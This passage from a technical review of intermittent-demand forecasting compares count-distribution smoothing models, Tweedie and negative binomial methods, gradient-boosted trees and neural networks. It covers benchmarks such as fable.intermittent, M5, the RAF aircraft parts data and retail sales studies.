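A static distribution gives the same probabilities for every future period. The usual way to make it respond to recent demand is to smooth its mean μ:

μₜ = αyₜ₋₁ + θȳ + (1 − α − θ)μₜ₋₁

Here y is demand and ȳ is its average over the training data. With θ = 0, this is simple exponential smoothing. A positive θ damps the process by pulling the mean back towards ȳ.

The formula gives the distribution for the next period directly. For later periods, a program draws a value at random, updates the mean as if that value had occurred, draws the next value, and repeats the process thousands of times.

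Without damping, these simulated series can get stuck at zero, as Snyder and colleagues warn. Each simulated zero lowers the mean and makes another zero more likely. For a Poisson distribution, the probability of no further demand is e^(−μ/α). Simple smoothing with α = 0.2 put the seal's mean at 0.32 after ten months, so about one simulated future in five would contain no further demand. The average over all simulations stays at 0.32 because the mean drifts upwards in some of the other simulations.

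INGARCH models, a family of autoregressive models for counts, use almost the same equation. *Theory and Inference for a Class of Observation-driven Models* (2012) gives the Poisson version, in which the mean is a constant plus weighted values of the previous mean and count. The process is stable if the two weights sum to less than one. Replacing the constant with θȳ gives damped smoothing.

*State-Space Representation of INGARCH Models and Their Application in Insurance* (2025) favors a negative binomial version because insurance counts are often overdispersed. Letting the mean of a Poisson model change over time adds some variance, but usually not much. With a weight of 0.2 on the latest count and 0.6 on the previous mean, the long-run variance is only 11% above the mean, far less than in typical spare-parts data.

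The mean can also include a seasonal pattern. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) adds seasonal and calendar terms to a negative binomial model. A count distribution does not reduce the number of events needed to estimate those terms well.

### Score-driven models

Exponential smoothing gives the same weight to every unit of surprise. Score-driven models, also called GAS models, instead update the mean using the score, which is the slope of the log probability of the latest value with respect to a parameter. If the parameter is the logarithm of the mean, the scores are:

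Poisson: s = y − μ

Negative binomial: s = (y − μ)/(1 + μ/r)

For the seal, with a mean of 0.67 and r = 0.62, an order of four gives a score of 3.3 under the Poisson and 1.6 under the negative binomial, because a large order is less improbable under the negative binomial. If the model adds 0.2 times the score to the logarithm of the mean, the order nearly doubles the Poisson mean but raises the negative binomial mean by only 38%. *BNB autoregressions for modeling integer-valued time series with extreme observations* (2019) uses a distribution with a heavier tail. Its score has an upper limit, so even an enormous order can raise the mean by only a limited amount.

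In *Lumpy and intermittent retail demand forecasts with score-driven models*, Sarlo, Fernandes and Borenstein (2023) derived Poisson, negative binomial and hurdle versions of these models and reported that they performed well on data from a large Brazilian retailer. Their negative binomial model, GAS-NB, has a moving level and a seasonal component. Damato and colleagues compared local and global models and found that GAS-NB had the lowest loss of five local methods at the 99% quantile on Carparts. But its RMSSE was higher than that of the historical distribution on both RAF (0.80 against 0.61) and M5 (2.07 against 0.98). The seasonal component may explain the RAF result, since those parts have too few events to estimate monthly effects. The M5 series are long, so the M5 result probably has another cause.

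The choice of software can also affect forecasts for an item that has been out of stock. The R package *gasmodel* (2024) resets the mean to a starting value when an observation is missing. Marking a stockout as missing avoids a false zero, but in *gasmodel* it also discards the model's estimate of recent demand.

### Separating occurrence from size

The intermittent exponential smoothing model, iETS, keeps Croston's separation of occurrence and size but gives it a statistical model. Svetunkov, Boylan and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting intermittent data with complex patterns*, write demand as:

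yₜ = oₜzₜ

Here o indicates whether demand occurs, as in TSB, and z is the size of the demand. One smoothing process tracks the probability that o equals one, and another, with multiplicative errors, tracks the level of z. The version Damato and colleagues tested uses a gamma distribution for size and an information criterion to select one of several occurrence models, which can represent demand that is building up or dying out.

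In TweedieGP (Damato, Azzimonti and Corani, 2025, *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*), a single Gaussian process controls both parts. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. The model assumes that the level of demand follows a smooth curve, uses the data to find which curves are plausible, and makes them positive with the function log(1 + eˣ). Each positive curve gives the mean of a Tweedie distribution whose φ and ρ stay fixed for each series. The forecast averages over many plausible curves, so uncertainty about the level widens the predictive distribution.

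They also paired the same Gaussian process with a negative binomial, which isolates the effect of the distribution. Across five datasets, the two models' losses at the median never differed by more than 0.01. At the 99% quantile, the Tweedie model had a lower loss than the negative binomial on three datasets (for example, 2.09 against 2.21 on RAF), tied on M5 and did worse on Auto. Replacing the full Tweedie density with the simplified "Tweedie loss", often used to train boosted trees, raised the 99% loss on M5 from 1.16 to 1.37 but the median loss only from 1.79 to 1.80.

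TWEES (2026) also uses a Tweedie distribution, but with two smoothing recursions. The first is the equation for the mean given above. The second applies the same formula to the probability of demand, π:

πₜ = α′oₜ₋₁ + θ′ō + (1 − α′ − θ′)πₜ₋₁

Here ō is the share of training periods with demand, and α′ and θ′ are separate smoothing parameters. The model then sets φ so that the Tweedie's chance of zero equals 1 − π:

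φₜ = μₜ^(2−ρ) / [(2 − ρ)(−log(1 − πₜ))]

Suppose the seal's mean is 0.67 and its chance of zero demand is 67%, and then four seals go out in one order. With both smoothing constants at 0.1 and no damping, TWEES raises the mean to 1.0 and lowers the chance of zero to 60%. The rest of the rise in the mean comes from a larger expected order size. The negative binomial from the previous example, with the same smoothed mean and a fixed ratio of variance to mean, lowers the chance of zero from 64% to 51%. In effect, a larger order also raises its estimate of how often orders occur.

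### The fable.intermittent benchmark

In September 2026, Damato and colleagues published a comparison of TWEES and ten other local methods, along with an R package, *fable.intermittent*, that implements them. They compared the methods on Auto, RAF and two daily datasets, Pasta and TinyM5. Pasta contains five years of sales of 118 pasta products, with 24% zeros. TinyM5 contains 280 series from M5, with 51% zeros.

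Each method forecast two successive test periods, using all earlier data for training. The horizon was 6 months for Auto, 12 months for RAF and 28 days for the daily datasets. The methods used only past sales, even though the Pasta data also include promotions. The table shows the average RMSSE of each method's mean forecast.

| Method | Distribution and dynamics | Auto | Pasta | RAF | TinyM5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
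| EMPSD | Historical distribution | **0.838** | 0.740 | 0.703 | 0.899 |
| PARAMSD | Best-fitting of five static formulas | **0.838** | 0.740 | 0.703 | 0.899 |
| TWEES | Tweedie, smoothed mean and occurrence | 0.839 | 0.731 | **0.702** | **0.830** |
| NEGBINES | Negative binomial, smoothed mean | 0.840 | **0.730** | 0.704 | 0.835 |
| HSPES | Hurdle-shifted Poisson, smoothed occurrence and size | 0.840 | 0.733 | 0.703 | 0.837 |
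| BETANBB | Negative binomial, Bayesian updating | 0.848 | 0.738 | 0.709 | 0.841 |
| GAMPOISB | Poisson with a gamma-distributed mean, Bayesian updating | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.720 | 0.882 |
| WSS | Resampled sizes, occurrence depends on previous period | 0.883 | 0.762 | 0.722 | 0.907 |
| VZ | Resampled sizes and intervals | 0.839 | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.904 |
| MARWAL | Normal, ARMA plus switching between zero and demand | 0.852 | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.854 |
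| NNARMA | Normal, ARMA with seasonal factors | 1.611 | 0.753 | 0.715 | 0.844 |

No method meaningfully beat the historical distribution on Auto or RAF. TWEES beat it by 0.001 on RAF, a gap too small to matter even if it is real. Tracking the level adds error when the level is steady. An average of 72 months adds about 1.4% to the squared error, while exponential smoothing with α = 0.1 adds about 5.3%. A smoothing model can avoid most of this added error by estimating an α close to zero, but then its forecast is nearly static.

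On TinyM5, TWEES had a 7.7% lower RMSSE than the historical distribution. These series have more than 1,850 training days, and the historical distribution gives a sale from five years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. A fairer test of the smoothing models would include a historical distribution based on only the last few months. Damato and colleagues suggest giving recent observations more weight in static models.

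NNARMA's result on Auto is consistent with the previous section's warning about fitting seasonal models to short histories. The model had to estimate seasonal factors from only 12 or 18 months of training data.

The next table gives quantile losses for six of the methods, divided by the naive forecast's average error. The losses omit the factor of 2 in the earlier formula, so the 50% column shows half the usual MASE.

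| Method | RAF 50% | RAF 83.5% | RAF 99.5% | TinyM5 50% | TinyM5 83.5% | TinyM5 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical distribution | 0.316 | 0.532 | 0.234 | 0.631 | 0.716 | 0.078 |
| PARAMSD | 0.316 | 0.535 | 0.221 | 0.632 | 0.717 | 0.079 |
| TWEES | 0.316 | 0.532 | 0.221 | 0.570 | 0.609 | 0.084 |
| NEGBINES | 0.316 | 0.533 | 0.215 | 0.575 | 0.617 | 0.101 |
| HSPES | 0.316 | 0.539 | 0.241 | 0.575 | 0.606 | 0.116 |
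| MARWAL | 0.536 | 0.749 | 0.309 | 0.668 | 0.730 | 0.207 |

The dynamic count models still led on TinyM5 at the 50% and 83.5% quantiles, but at 99.5% the historical distribution beat TWEES. VZ, which also reuses past demands, had the lowest loss at that level, 0.071. Five years of daily data contain about nine days above the 99.5% quantile, so past values describe rare peaks fairly well without a formula.

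Damato and colleagues compared the methods using a model confidence set, a procedure that drops the worst methods until the rest are statistically indistinguishable. TWEES and NEGBINES both remained in the set for every TinyM5 measure. The benchmark therefore supports smoothing a suitable count distribution on these data, but it does not show that the Tweedie is better than the negative binomial.

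### Why a normal distribution can have a good mean and poor quantiles

MARWAL tied for second place on RAF by RMSSE, but its loss at the median was 70% higher than the historical distribution's. MARWAL forecasts a normal distribution and sets negative values to zero, which doesn't change the median if the mean is positive. Its median forecast is therefore the mean of that normal distribution, but the correct median for a RAF part is usually zero.

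If demand occurs with probability p and always exceeds the overall mean when it occurs, forecasting the mean gives an expected absolute error 2(1 − p) times that of forecasting zero. With 90% zeros, as in RAF, the ratio is 1.8. The observed ratios were 1.70 for MARWAL and 1.74 for NNARMA.

A normal distribution can overestimate some quantiles of sparse demand and underestimate the upper tail. Suppose a part sells 14 units in one month out of ten and nothing in the others. Its mean is 1.4 and its standard deviation is 4.2. A normal distribution with those values has an 80% quantile of 4.9, but the correct value is zero. Its 99.5% quantile is 12.2, which demand exceeds in 10% of months instead of 0.5%. RMSSE evaluates only the mean forecast, so neither error affects it.

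Adding an interval to a point forecast can cause similar problems. In the TweedieGP study, Damato and colleagues used conformal inference to build a distribution around ADIDA's forecasts from the size of its past errors. On RAF, ADIDA's loss with this method was 3.79 at the 99% quantile, compared with 2.12 for the historical distribution.

### Why differences grow in the upper tail

In the *fable.intermittent* benchmark, the worst RMSSE among all eleven methods on RAF was 6% above the best, while the worst loss at the 99.5% quantile was 79% above the best. On TinyM5, the gaps were 9% and 192%.

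Most methods forecast zero at the centre of a sparse distribution, but their forecasts differ at the 99.5% quantile. The loss at that quantile penalises each unit of under-forecasting 199 times as heavily as each unit of over-forecasting, so a tail that is slightly too short can increase the loss substantially. On TinyM5, HSPES was close to TWEES on RMSSE, but its loss at the 99.5% quantile was 38% higher because it models order sizes with a shifted Poisson, which has a light tail.

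Software can matter as much as the distribution. In the TweedieGP study, iETS had a loss of 3.23 at the 99% quantile on M5. In Damato and colleagues' later comparison of local and global models, its loss was 1.39, while the losses of TweedieGP and the historical distribution changed by only 0.01. The later study included about 5% more series, which cannot easily explain a change in only one method. It also cited a newer version of the iETS software and described a slightly different way of selecting the occurrence model, so the earlier result may reflect the program more than iETS itself.

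### Reconciling product and total forecasts

Forecasts for products, brands and total sales usually don't add up when different models produce them. Reconciliation adjusts them so that the product forecasts sum to the brand forecasts and the brand forecasts sum to the total. It can also improve the product forecasts if the totals contain useful information, for example about a change in overall demand.

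Damato and colleagues tested this on Pasta, which has 118 products from four brands. They forecast the products with TWEES and the five aggregate series with ETS, which suits them because they are smooth. They compared three reconciliation methods designed for such mixed forecasts. One, BUIS, draws many possible sets of product sales and gives more weight to those whose totals are probable under the brand and total forecasts. For comparison, they also forecast all 123 series with ETS and reconciled the forecasts with MinT, a standard method that relies on normal distributions.

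| Forecasts | RMSSE | 50% | 83.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS for every series | 0.803 | 0.510 | 0.492 | 0.159 | 0.060 |
| ETS reconciled with MinT | 0.799 | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.158 | 0.058 |
| TWEES for products, ETS for aggregates | 0.741 | 0.421 | 0.380 | **0.138** | **0.052** |
| Mixed forecasts reconciled with BUIS | **0.733** | **0.413** | **0.367** | 0.139 | 0.057 |
| Mixed forecasts reconciled with MixCond | 0.735 | **0.413** | 0.368 | 0.142 | 0.060 |
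| Mixed forecasts reconciled with TDcond | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.396 | 0.159 | 0.058 |

Switching the product forecasts from ETS to TWEES lowered the RMSSE by 7.7%. Reconciling with BUIS lowered it by another 1.1%. But it also raised the loss at the 99.5% quantile by about 10%, possibly because using information from the totals narrows the product distributions too much.

Products make up 118 of the 123 series, so these averages are weak evidence of whether the brand and total forecasts improved. A planner who mainly needs high quantiles for individual products would do better with the unreconciled forecasts here, but the less accurate reconciled forecasts may be acceptable when plans must be consistent across products and brands.

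### What the distribution changes and what it leaves alone

Comparing the historical distribution with PARAMSD isolates the effect of the formula, because both are static and have nearly the same mean. Their RMSSE was identical to three decimal places on all four datasets. But on Auto, PARAMSD's loss at the 99.5% quantile was 0.052, against 0.100 for the historical distribution.

With 18 months of data, the historical distribution's 99.5% quantile is the largest monthly count observed. If months are independent and ties are rare, the next month has about a 5% chance of exceeding it, ten times the intended rate. A distribution defined by a formula can assign probability to counts above that maximum. Its advantage over the historical distribution at this quantile was 6% on RAF and 4% on Pasta, but it disappeared on TinyM5, whose long history already contains many peaks.

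An earlier experiment by Snyder and colleagues separated the effect of the distribution from the effect of letting the mean change over time. They fitted models to 45 months of data for 1,046 parts from the Carparts collection and forecast the next six months, one month at a time. The table shows their results, converted to percentage reductions relative to a static Poisson.

| Model | Reduction in CRPS | Reduction in MASE |
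|---|---|---|
| Static negative binomial | 13% | 0% |
| Poisson with damped smoothing | 15% | 14% |
| Negative binomial with damped smoothing | 23% | 15% |
| All-zero forecast | 10% | 50% |

Replacing the static Poisson with a negative binomial improved the forecast distribution without changing the point forecast, which was the mean in both cases. Smoothing the mean improved both the distribution and the point forecast. The all-zero forecast also beat the static Poisson on both measures, so these percentages partly reflect a weak benchmark.

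The choice of parts may also affect the size of the gains. Snyder and colleagues kept only parts with at least ten months of demand and some demand in the last 15 months, which include the test period. This removed the sparsest parts and those that had gone out of use. Even among the remaining parts, a static model had the best Akaike information criterion for 60%. Using the damped negative binomial for every part still gave a better average score than choosing a model for each part.

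Whether forecasting the full distribution is worth the effort depends on the decision. Svetunkov and Boylan (2023), in *iETS*, note that firms often use mean demand to decide when to stop selling a product, but need quantiles to decide how much to reorder. A better count distribution will usually have little effect on the decision to stop selling unless it also improves the estimate of the mean, but it can change the order quantity even if the mean stays the same.

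## Gradient-boosted trees

The count models in the previous section are fitted to each series separately, mostly using its own past. Gradient boosting treats forecasting as ordinary regression. Each row of a table describes one item in one period, and rows from thousands of items can train a single model. Prices, promotions and product groups become extra columns.

### How boosting works

Boosting builds a forecast from many small decision trees:

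1. Give every row the same starting forecast, such as average demand.
2. Calculate each row's error.
3. Fit a small tree that uses yes-or-no questions about the inputs to group rows with similar errors.
4. Add a fraction of each group's average error to its forecast, then return to step 2.

The starting forecast for the pump-seal series is 0.78 seals, the average of months 4 to 12. If the first tree splits these months by whether the last demand came at least three months earlier, the three months that qualify average 1.67 seals, 0.89 above the starting forecast, and the other six average 0.33, 0.44 below it. If each tree corrects a tenth of the error, the two forecasts become 0.87 and 0.73. A real model adds hundreds more trees. With only nine rows, they would soon overfit to the order of four seals in month 11, so boosting needs many series and a validation period.

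LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are the best-known libraries for gradient boosting. In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) attribute much of their success to how well they work without modification. Neural networks need carefully scaled inputs, but rescaling an input barely affects a tree, because only the order of the values matters. Trees also handle inputs that are mostly zero well.

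### Turning a series into a table

The table below shows the rows for months 8 and 11 of the seal series, transposed to fit. The demand figures come from the series, and the other inputs are invented.

| Input | Row for month 8 | Row for month 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand one month ago | 0 | 0 |
| Demand two months ago | 0 | 0 |
| Demand three months ago | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of last three months | 0 | 0.33 |
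| Mean of last six months | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Months since last demand | 4 | 3 |
| Calendar month | August | November |
| Price | £12 | £12 |
| Promotion or planned overhaul | no | yes |
| Product group | pump parts | pump parts |
| **Demand to forecast** | **1** | **4** |

Every input must be available when the forecast is made. A firm knows its own planned prices but not its competitors' future ones, and a rolling mean that included month 11 would reveal part of the value being forecast. The inputs also determine how much of a part's sales history the model can use. If two parts in the same group have sold nothing for six months, the model can use these columns to distinguish them only by price and the time since their last demand.

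### Forecasting several periods ahead

At the end of month 10, the row for month 12 lacks the demand for month 11. A recursive forecast first predicts month 11, uses that prediction in place of the actual demand, and then predicts month 12. A direct forecast predicts month 12 using only the data available at the end of month 10. It can use a separate model for each number of steps ahead, or one model that takes the number of steps ahead as an input. Damato and colleagues used a single model of this kind, built with LightGBM.

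Recursive forecasts are awkward for sparse counts because each forecast becomes an input to the next. If the forecast for month 11 is 0.4 seals, the model receives a value that never appeared in its training data, and "months since last demand" no longer has a clear meaning. Direct forecasts avoid this, but the further ahead they predict, the older the sales they rely on.

Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, ran LightGBM both ways on five successive 28-day periods of M5 data. The recursive version still had the lower error for individual items within stores in all five periods, by about 2% on average.

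### The choice of loss

The loss, which is the error measure that the trees minimise during training, determines what they estimate, just as an accuracy measure determines the best point forecast. Trees trained with squared error, Poisson or Tweedie loss estimate the mean. In the earlier worked example, where demand averages 1.5 per period, a well-trained model would forecast 1.5 with any of these three losses, zero with absolute error and six with quantile loss at the 90% level.

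The loss determines which quantity a gradient-boosted model estimates, so changing it can move the forecast from zero to six. Switching from LightGBM to XGBoost with the same loss changes only how well the model estimates that quantity.

The three losses that estimate the mean differ in how they weight busy and slow items. With μ for the forecast and y for actual demand:

Poisson loss = μ − y log μ

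Tweedie loss = μ^(2−ρ)/(2−ρ) − yμ^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ)

The expected penalty for a forecast that is a few per cent too high grows with the item's mean sales, μ. It is proportional to μ² under squared error, μ under the Poisson loss and μ^(2−ρ) under the Tweedie loss. Under squared error, the same percentage error is therefore penalised 10,000 times as heavily on an item that sells 200 a day as on one that sells two. The ratio is 100 under Poisson and 10 under Tweedie with ρ = 1.5. A model trained on squared error in raw units mostly learns to forecast the best sellers.

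The Tweedie loss keeps only the terms of the Tweedie log-density that involve the mean, and the user fixes ρ in advance. Fitting the full density also requires estimating the dispersion φ, and often ρ. Without φ, the loss gives a mean but not the probability of zero or any quantiles. With a mean of 3 and ρ = 1.5, for example, the probability of zero is 3% if φ is 1 and 42% if φ is 4. This is why replacing the density with the loss in the previous section's TweedieGP experiment reduced accuracy mainly at the 99% quantile.

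Januschowski and colleagues use the recurrent network DeepAR on M5 to show how much the loss can matter. Its average quantile loss at the item-in-store level was 0.440 with its default Student's t distribution, which is continuous and symmetric, and 0.347 with a negative binomial. The winner of the competition's uncertainty track, which used boosted trees, scored 0.336, so changing the distribution closed about nine-tenths of the gap. A comparison with the default DeepAR would have overstated the trees' advantage as 24% rather than about 3%.

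### The M5 competition

The M5 competition ran on the data-science site Kaggle from March to June 2020, with one track for point forecasts and another for nine quantiles. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the point-forecast track, which attracted 5,507 teams. Each team forecast 28 days of Walmart sales for 30,490 item-store combinations, and the organisers summed these to get forecasts for states, categories and the whole company.

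The M5 organisers scored forecasts by root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) because absolute errors would have favoured forecasts close to zero. Within each of the twelve levels of aggregation, series with higher dollar sales had more weight. The levels counted equally, so the item-in-store series made up 71% of all series but only a twelfth of the score.

The best benchmark applied exponential smoothing to each item in each store and added up the forecasts. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat it. The number would have been 672 if every team had selected its best submission, so misleading validation results probably kept many teams from beating the benchmark.

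YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won with 220 LightGBM models, averaging the forecasts of six of them for each series. The table shows the top five entries and their weighted RMSSE.

| Place | Model | Loss | Company total | Item in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LightGBM, recursive and direct | Tweedie | 0.199 | 0.884 |
| 2 | LightGBM, adjusted to a neural network's forecasts of totals | Custom, asymmetric | 0.186 | 0.907 |
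| 3 | 43 recurrent neural networks | Modified Tweedie | 0.236 | 0.875 |
| 4 | LightGBM, one model per store and week ahead | Tweedie | 0.254 | 0.886 |
| 5 | LightGBM by department, rescaled to recent sales | Poisson | 0.213 | 0.897 |
| – | Exponential smoothing benchmark | – | 0.426 | 0.915 |

The networks that placed third in the M5 had the lowest error of the five at the item-in-store level. They also used a Tweedie loss, which Januschowski and colleagues say no deep-learning forecasting package offered at the time. The M5 result is therefore weak evidence that trees suit sparse data better than networks do.

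The winner's advantage over exponential smoothing depended heavily on the level of aggregation.

| Level | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| State | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% |
| Store | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Category | 0.478 | 0.277 | 42% |
| Department | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% |
| State and category | 0.577 | 0.390 | 32% |
| State and department | 0.654 | 0.474 | 28% |
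| Store and category | 0.643 | 0.480 | 25% |
| Store and department | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Item, all stores | 1.012 | 0.966 | 4.5% |
| Item in state | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4.1% |
| **Item in store** | **0.915** | **0.884** | **3.4%** |
| Average | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% |

Most of the often-quoted 22% improvement comes from forecasting totals. For a single item in a store, the average of two simple exponential smoothing benchmarks scored 0.905 and achieved about a third of the winner's gain.

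The same forecasts can be much better for the total but barely better for individual items if they correct an error that all items share. Suppose 10,000 items each sell two units a day on average, with independent Poisson variation, and a model overestimates every item by 0.1 units. This adds only 0.5% to the expected squared error for each item. In the total, the overestimates add up to 1,000 units, and the square of that error is 50 times the variance of the random variation.

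Shared errors also make results for totals unstable. When Ma and Fildes reran the winner's method on five periods, its score for the company total ranged from 0.201, in the period that decided the competition, to 0.540. A LightGBM model that forecast sales by store and department, then divided them among the items, beat the winner's method overall in the other four periods. The winner's item-in-store scores were steadier, at 0.823 to 0.866. Its small gain at that level is therefore more credible than its large gain for the company total, although Ma and Fildes did not run exponential smoothing on the other four periods. Their local benchmark, a Lasso regression without past sales as inputs, was weaker, scoring 0.953 in the final period against 0.915 for exponential smoothing.

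Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, found that the M5 winner had a lower squared error than exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of series. The runner-up did so on 6.7%, which Kolassa attributes at least partly to its whole-number forecasts. Exponential smoothing beat all five prizewinners on 19.3% of series.

### Pooling, covariates and combination

Unlike exponential smoothing, the winning methods pooled data from many series, used covariates (inputs other than past sales) and averaged several models. The organisers' benchmarks and Ma and Fildes's reruns help to separate the effects of these three differences. In the table below, the LightGBM scores are averages over five periods, and the other scores are from the last of those periods only.

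| Change | Effect on error, item in store | Effect on error, company total |
|---|---|---|
| One neural network for all series instead of one per series | −2.4% | −1% |
| One random forest for all series instead of one per series | −0.9% | +11% |
| One recursive LightGBM model instead of 70, one per department in each store | −1.2% | +28% |
| Adding special events and food-assistance days to exponential smoothing | +0.2% | −26% |
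| Averaging the winner's six LightGBM models, compared with their average score | −1.0% | −24% |

Pooling helped slightly at the item-in-store level but did not make trees better than exponential smoothing. The global random forest, which averages many independent trees instead of boosting them, scored 0.932 at that level. Its inputs were short windows of past sales and two summary statistics for each series, with no price or calendar data.

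The test of covariates is less informative for individual items because it applied exponential smoothing to the company total and then divided the forecast in fixed proportions. A price cut on one product therefore could not affect its share. Makridakis and colleagues report that several top teams found price inputs important, but no published score compares the same LightGBM model with and without them. Kolassa suspects that exponential smoothing did well because Walmart relies little on promotions. At a shop with frequent promotions, trees given the promotion schedule could have a much larger advantage, though much of it would come from the schedule itself.

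Combining models mainly stabilised the totals. For individual items, the average of the winner's six models was no better than a single recursive model trained on all the series (0.841 against 0.833). The 3.4% gain over exponential smoothing at the item-in-store level therefore probably has several small causes, and the published experiments do not separate their effects.

### Quantiles from boosted trees

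A boosted-tree model normally produces one number for each row. The simplest way to obtain quantiles is to train a separate model for each quantile with quantile loss. Another way is to add past forecast errors to the point forecast. A third, distributional boosting, trains the trees to output the parameters of a distribution such as the negative binomial. Damato and colleagues used distributional boosting, and in their comparison of local and global models they found LightGBM better at point forecasts than at probabilistic ones.

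Januschowski and colleagues also describe the level set forecaster, which groups training rows that received similar point forecasts and uses the actual values in each group as the predictive distribution. If the model forecasts 0.4 for an item, the 99% quantile comes from the actual values in all training rows with forecasts near 0.4. This keeps the zeros and the long tail without assuming a formula for the distribution.

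When a method for turning point forecasts into quantile forecasts was applied to the winning point forecasts from M5, its quantile loss at the item-in-store level was 3.6% higher than that of the uncertainty track's winner at the median and 57% higher at the 99.5% quantile. Its average loss, 0.356, was still lower than those of two of the top five entries in that track. Good point forecasts were therefore enough to come close to the winner's accuracy near the centre of the distribution, but not in the upper tail.

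Much simpler methods also did well at this level. On the uncertainty track's data, Kolassa found that the historical distribution was competitive with the top 50 entries for items in stores, with a weighted quantile loss of 0.312. Calculating the distribution separately for each weekday lowered the loss to 0.310, and a static Poisson scored 0.360. The organisers' ARIMA benchmark seems to have beaten all three, perhaps because it follows changes in the level of sales.

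Online shops have even sparser data, because they can stock more products than physical shops. In *Scalable probabilistic forecasting in retail with gradient boosted trees*, Long, Bui and colleagues (2024) worked with hundreds of thousands of series from a large e-commerce company. To keep the computation manageable, they trained trees on more aggregated sales and used those forecasts to produce forecasts at lower levels. This simpler approach would have placed in the top 50 on the M5 data. Eleven of the twelve M5 levels are aggregates, so the placing is better evidence that the approach forecasts totals well than that it forecasts single items well.

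### The 2026 study of aircraft parts

Unlike the M5 series, the RAF series are short, have no price data and show less frequent demand. In September 2026, Kislinskii and Hameed compared CatBoost and XGBoost with local methods on all 5,000 RAF parts. They also tested a hybrid in which a CatBoost classifier predicts whether demand will occur and IMAPA, which averages forecasts from several time scales, forecasts the quantity. The table gives the results before rounding.

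| Method | MAE, 3 months | MAE, 12 months | RMSSE, 3 months | RMSSE, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 2.767 | 2.666 | 0.512 | 0.626 |
| ETS | 2.573 | 2.461 | 0.482 | 0.617 |
| TSB | 2.379 | 2.283 | 0.456 | 0.624 |
| IMAPA | 2.400 | 2.285 | 0.462 | 0.604 |
| CatBoost | 2.315 | 1.930 | 0.710 | 0.704 |
| XGBoost | 2.557 | 2.533 | 0.952 | 1.268 |
| IMAPA with CatBoost | **1.802** | **1.852** | **0.417** | **0.596** |

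Among the single methods, CatBoost had the lowest MAE at three and twelve months and nearly tied with TSB at six. Its RMSSE was worse than that of every classical and specialised method at all three horizons. Kislinskii and Hameed attribute this difference to occasional large errors.

The inputs may explain those errors. Apart from the calendar and the month when a part first sold, the listed inputs cover only the last six months. A part with demand in 10% of months has a 53% chance of selling nothing in six months, and the recent inputs then don't show whether it usually sells singly or by the hundred. Forecasting one unit too many gives a small scaled error for a part that sells by the hundred but a large one for a part that sells singly. The local methods use each part's whole history, so the comparison partly reflects the choice of inputs. CatBoost and XGBoost had access to the same inputs,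 yet their RMSSE differed by 34% at three months, which suggests that settings or input selection also mattered a great deal.

The hybrid reduced IMAPA's MAE by 19% to 25% and its RMSSE by 1% to 10%. But forecasts near zero tend to score well on MAE when data are this sparse, and the study doesn't include an all-zero forecast for comparison. RAF parts average about 14 units in the 10% of months with demand, or roughly 1.4 units a month overall, so forecasting zero every month would give an MAE of about 1.4. Unless demand in the test period was unusually high, the all-zero forecast would have had a lower MAE than every method in the table.

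A simple calculation roughly estimates how much the hybrid could have gained without any skill. Suppose every part has a 10% chance each month of an order for 14 units, and IMAPA correctly forecasts the mean of 1.4. A hybrid with no skill then replaces the forecasts for a random half of the parts with zeros.

| Horizon | MAE, reported change | MAE, random zeros | RMSSE, reported change | RMSSE, random zeros |
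|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −25% | −22% | −10% | −13% |
| 6 months | −19% | −22% | −3% | −7% |
| 12 months | −19% | −22% | −1% | −2% |

Random zeros could therefore account for almost all of the reported gain in MAE, and also for the gain in RMSSE, which favours low forecasts when the test period is short. The classifier may still have some skill, but these scores cannot show it. IMAPA's forecast already averages over months with and without demand, so setting half the forecasts to zero and leaving the rest unchanged would halve the total forecast. A planner who used the hybrid to order stock could run short even though its MAE was the lowest in the study.

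Reporting the bias and adding a classifier that chooses zeros at random would settle much of this. The evidence also comes from one dataset and one test period at the end of the series. The three horizons overlap, so they are not three independent tests.

### Trees and neural networks on shop sales

Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between trees and networks in *Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models for retail sales forecasting*. They used 46,841 daily sales series for hygiene products from 446 shops in Southeast Europe. About 68% of the days had no sales, and average sales were about 3.7 units a week. The models forecast daily sales over 26 weeks, and the scores below are the RMSE of the weekly totals. A neural network filled gaps in the training data in two of the four set-ups.

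| Model | One model per product group | One model for all products | Per group, gaps filled | All products, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | **4.83** | 5.05 | **6.03** | **6.11** |
| LightGBM | 4.85 | **4.95** | 10.76 | 7.93 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 7.77 | 14.06 | 15.58 | 7.13 |
| N-HiTS | 12.76 | 13.74 | 16.35 | 7.79 |
| N-BEATS | 13.63 | 13.74 | 15.36 | 7.85 |

In three of the four set-ups, N-HiTS and N-BEATS had larger errors than the simplest benchmark, a forecast of the historical mean, which had an error of 12.02. In the first set-up, XGBoost's error was 60% below the benchmark's.

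However, the trees and the networks performed different tasks. The trees forecast one day ahead, using actual sales up to the previous day, while the networks forecast all 182 days at once. Hobor and colleagues also ran the networks with daily updates and report no improvement, which makes it less likely that the difference in protocol explains the whole gap. But they did not run the trees 182 days ahead, so the table does not show how accurate the trees would be for a retailer that has to plan half a year in advance.

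Data preparation mattered as much as the choice of model. Filling the gaps more than doubled LightGBM's error when there was one model per product group, but nearly halved N-BEATS's error when one model covered all products. In the second set-up, N-BEATS and N-HiTS have identical scores on all eight measures, which suggests a mistake in the reported results. The study supports trying boosted trees first on sparse shop sales when forecasts can be updated every day. Its evidence against neural networks is weaker, because their results changed so much with data preparation.

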